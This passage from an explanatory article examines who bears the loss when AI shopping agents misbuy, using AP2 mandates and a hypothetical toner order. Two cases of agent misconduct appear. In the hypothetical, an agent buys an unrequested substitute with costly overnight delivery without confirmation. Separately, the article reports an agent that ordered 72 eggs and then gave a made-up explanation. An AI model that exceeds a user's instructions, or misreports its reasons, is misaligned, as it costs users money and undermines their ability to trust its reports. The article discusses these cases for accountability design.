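Luitel argues that each company's records need to connect to the next company's. A provider would sign a record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and sets limits for that task alone. Every request would carry a random reference number, so the seller and the payment service could file their records under the same task. The seller would check the limits before each purchase, and every company would keep its records in a form that reveals later changes. For the shirt, the user would get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to check out and the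 system had stopped it because buying wasn't authorised.

He credits AP2 with meeting some of these requirements, but says it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. The specification confirms this, since it explicitly leaves out dispute resolution, retention and retrieval. If an office discovers an unwanted toner subscription only when the subscription renews a year later, nobody may have kept the mandate.

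AP2's hashes connect the basket to the payment, and both to the limits, but they don't connect those limits to what the manager said. The complaint that the records don't connect is therefore only partly right about AP2. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request beside the structured version the user approved, so that an investigator could compare them. That would help more with the toner order than another signature on the payment.

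Defenders of these schemes reply that the schemes were built to supply evidence. The AP2 documentation says that the protocol should help payment networks establish accountability, for example by letting them compare the signed checkout with the customer's complaint. It adds that even if an agent chooses badly, the limits cap the damage. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* that when something goes wrong "everyone needs facts, not guesswork". PayPal also presents the mandates as verifiable evidence of what the user intended.

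This is a good answer to the complaint about fault. A technical standard can't determine who pays, and Wagman doubts that the companies writing these standards would assign losses well, because each would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else. The answer is weaker on the missing instruction, because what the manager typed is a fact, and a scheme meant to provide facts could reasonably include it.

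Luitel describes the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in Congress in July 2026. The bill would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for verifying delegation. It wouldn't expressly require records that connect across companies. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. NIST's own project on agent identity begins with agents working inside organisations, and has put off cases such as an office agent buying from an outside seller's website.

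### What the banks can see

Digital Transactions (2026) reported in May that the U.S. Payments Forum, a trade group of banks, sellers and card networks, saw no settled way to recognise agents' purchases or establish who is responsible when one goes wrong. In September, six banks called for an auditable record of what the customer had asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

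In November, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, also discussed how banks could verify a shopper's delegation to an agent. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but a bank can't apply that rule without knowing what the instructions were.

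AP2 wouldn't automatically solve the banks' problem. To protect privacy, it sends the basket to the seller and only the payment details to the wallet and the card network. The office's bank might learn that the agent paid a certain seller $105, and have a hash of the basket, but not know that the basket held a substitute cartridge. To find out, the bank would have to get the Checkout Mandate from the seller or the provider, and the current version of AP2 has no automatic way to request it.

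EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment access information about what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

### The toner dispute with only a payment log

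Suppose the manager reports the toner order as unauthorised, and the only evidence is the card record, which shows the new seller's name, the time, the total of $105 and the issuer's approval.

American law puts the burden on the issuer to prove that a disputed credit card use was authorised. The issuer first has to establish that the charge came from the office's account, which is easy here because the manager doesn't deny that the agent used the office's card.

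The issuer then asks whether the office had let the agent use the card, and the manager has to say yes. Under the American rules on people who exceed the authority a cardholder gave them, that answer alone may defeat the claim. The investigation can end before anyone asks what the manager told the agent to buy.

If the manager makes a claim against the provider instead, the manager must prove what the instruction was. The manager remembers asking for the usual toner. The provider replies that the office's settings allowed substitutes. The payment log can't help either of them, and it doesn't show that $25 of the total was for overnight delivery. The seller could supply an invoice showing that charge, but couldn't explain why the agent chose overnight delivery.

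So the office pays $105 for a cartridge it didn't want. A manager who had actually written "get any toner, as fast as possible" and then regretted it would get the same result, because the log can't be used to tell the two cases apart. An issuer that refunds such charges to keep customers happy would have to refund both.

### The same dispute with a full record

Suppose the provider recorded each step as it happened. The record contains the instruction, "reorder the usual printer toner", and the agent's interpretation, which was the $70 cartridge in the office's last six orders, all from the regular supplier. It also lists two alternatives that the agent rejected, which were to wait until Thursday for the usual cartridge or to buy the substitute with ordinary delivery for $86. The agent's stated reason for rejecting both was that the office might run out. A default setting that the manager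 had never opened allowed substitutes, and the agent didn't ask for confirmation.

| Question | Who has to show it | Payment log only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it the office's account? | Card issuer | Yes | Yes |
| Had the office let the agent use the card? | Card issuer | Yes, the manager admits it | Yes |
| What did the manager ask for? | Manager | Only the manager's memory | The exact words |
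| How did the agent understand it? | Provider | Unknown | The $70 cartridge |
| Did the agent have other options? | Manager | Unknown | Yes, two |
| Did the manager approve the final order? | Provider | Unknown | No |
| Did the instruction cover the order? | Provider, if it is treated as the agent | Nobody can tell | A matter of judgement |

The entry on how the agent understood the instruction damages the provider's case. If "usual" had seemed to fit two cartridges, the provider could have invoked the rule from *Ireland v Livingston* that protects an agent who picks one fair meaning in good faith. But the agent identified a single product and then bought a different one. Because software has no beliefs for a court to examine, the closest substitute is probably an interpretation recorded before the purchase.

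The provider would have to argue that the purpose of the instruction was to keep the office printing. The log can help a judge assess that argument but can't settle it. If it includes a low-toner warning from the printer, the agent would seem to have had good reason to guard against running out. If it includes no such evidence, the agent was guessing, and the guess cost $35 more than waiting. A judge would still have to decide whether a reasonable assistant would have sent a message first, and the log can't show how much the manager would have paid for speed.

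On these facts, the substitute and the overnight charge were probably both unauthorised. Even so, the seller would probably keep its $105, and the claim against the card issuer would probably still fail. But the office now has evidence for a $35 claim against the provider, if the provider's terms allow one.

A recorded confirmation would change the result much more. If the manager had said yes to a message that named the substitute, the new seller and the $25 charge, the provider could settle the dispute by producing the exchange. An entry reading "user approved" is much less useful because it doesn't show what the user was told. The record has to include the screen the manager saw, and perhaps how long the manager spent on it.

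### Who controls the evidence?

In the second version of the dispute, the provider wrote and stored nearly all the evidence, and the manager wanted to sue the provider. The provider has an interest in keeping records that help it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends logs of what an agent did, when and why, partly so that users can follow its decisions, but adds that the logs can also help a company show that the user authorised the agent. A provider could store every "yes" from the user and keep no record of how it ranked the sellers.

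AP2's signatures don't always help prove what the buyer authorised. In one of its two models, the user signs with a credential issued by someone the seller trusts. In the other, the provider shows the terms to the user and then signs with its own key. This may satisfy a seller that trusts the provider, but if the manager says no approval screen appeared, the signature is only the provider's claim that one did.

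The agent's stated reasons may be unreliable too. The agent that ordered 72 eggs for Matt Smith said it had misread a line on his shopping list, but the list had no such line. An explanation recorded before the purchase is better evidence than one given after a complaint, but a language model can still write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. The list of offers the agent found, with their prices, is more reliable because an investigator can compare it with the sellers' records.

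The provider could send the user a copy of the log when the agent places the order. It could also put a hash of the log in the seller's order record, which would expose later changes without showing the seller the contents. Neither method would reveal what the provider had left out of the log. The presumption that Cheong and colleagues proposed, against whoever controls the evidence, would give providers a reason to keep complete logs. The card industry used a similar incentive, which Wagman cites for a related purpose, when chip cards came in. The party that hadn't adopted the chip had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

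Stricter record-keeping also reduces the user's privacy. The provider has to keep the office's order history to show what "usual" meant, and it may have to keep calendar entries or messages to show why speed seemed important. Few offices would mind this for toner, but people may mind more if the records reveal which medicines they buy or why they need a lawyer.

AP2 protects users' privacy fairly well from the other companies in a purchase. It keeps users' conversations with the agent private, and the agent has to reveal only the limits that matter for the order. A toner seller on a list of five approved sellers would learn that it was on the list, but not who the other four were. The trusted surface can add decoy hashes so that the seller can't count the other sellers. But the provider already has the conversation, so these measures don't limit what it knows.

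A provider could keep the full log encrypted, release it only if the user complains, and delete it when the period for disputes ends. That would be a reasonable compromise, although the log might weaken the user's complaint. For example, a manager who opens the log to dispute a $25 delivery charge may find that the office paid the same charge in March without objecting.
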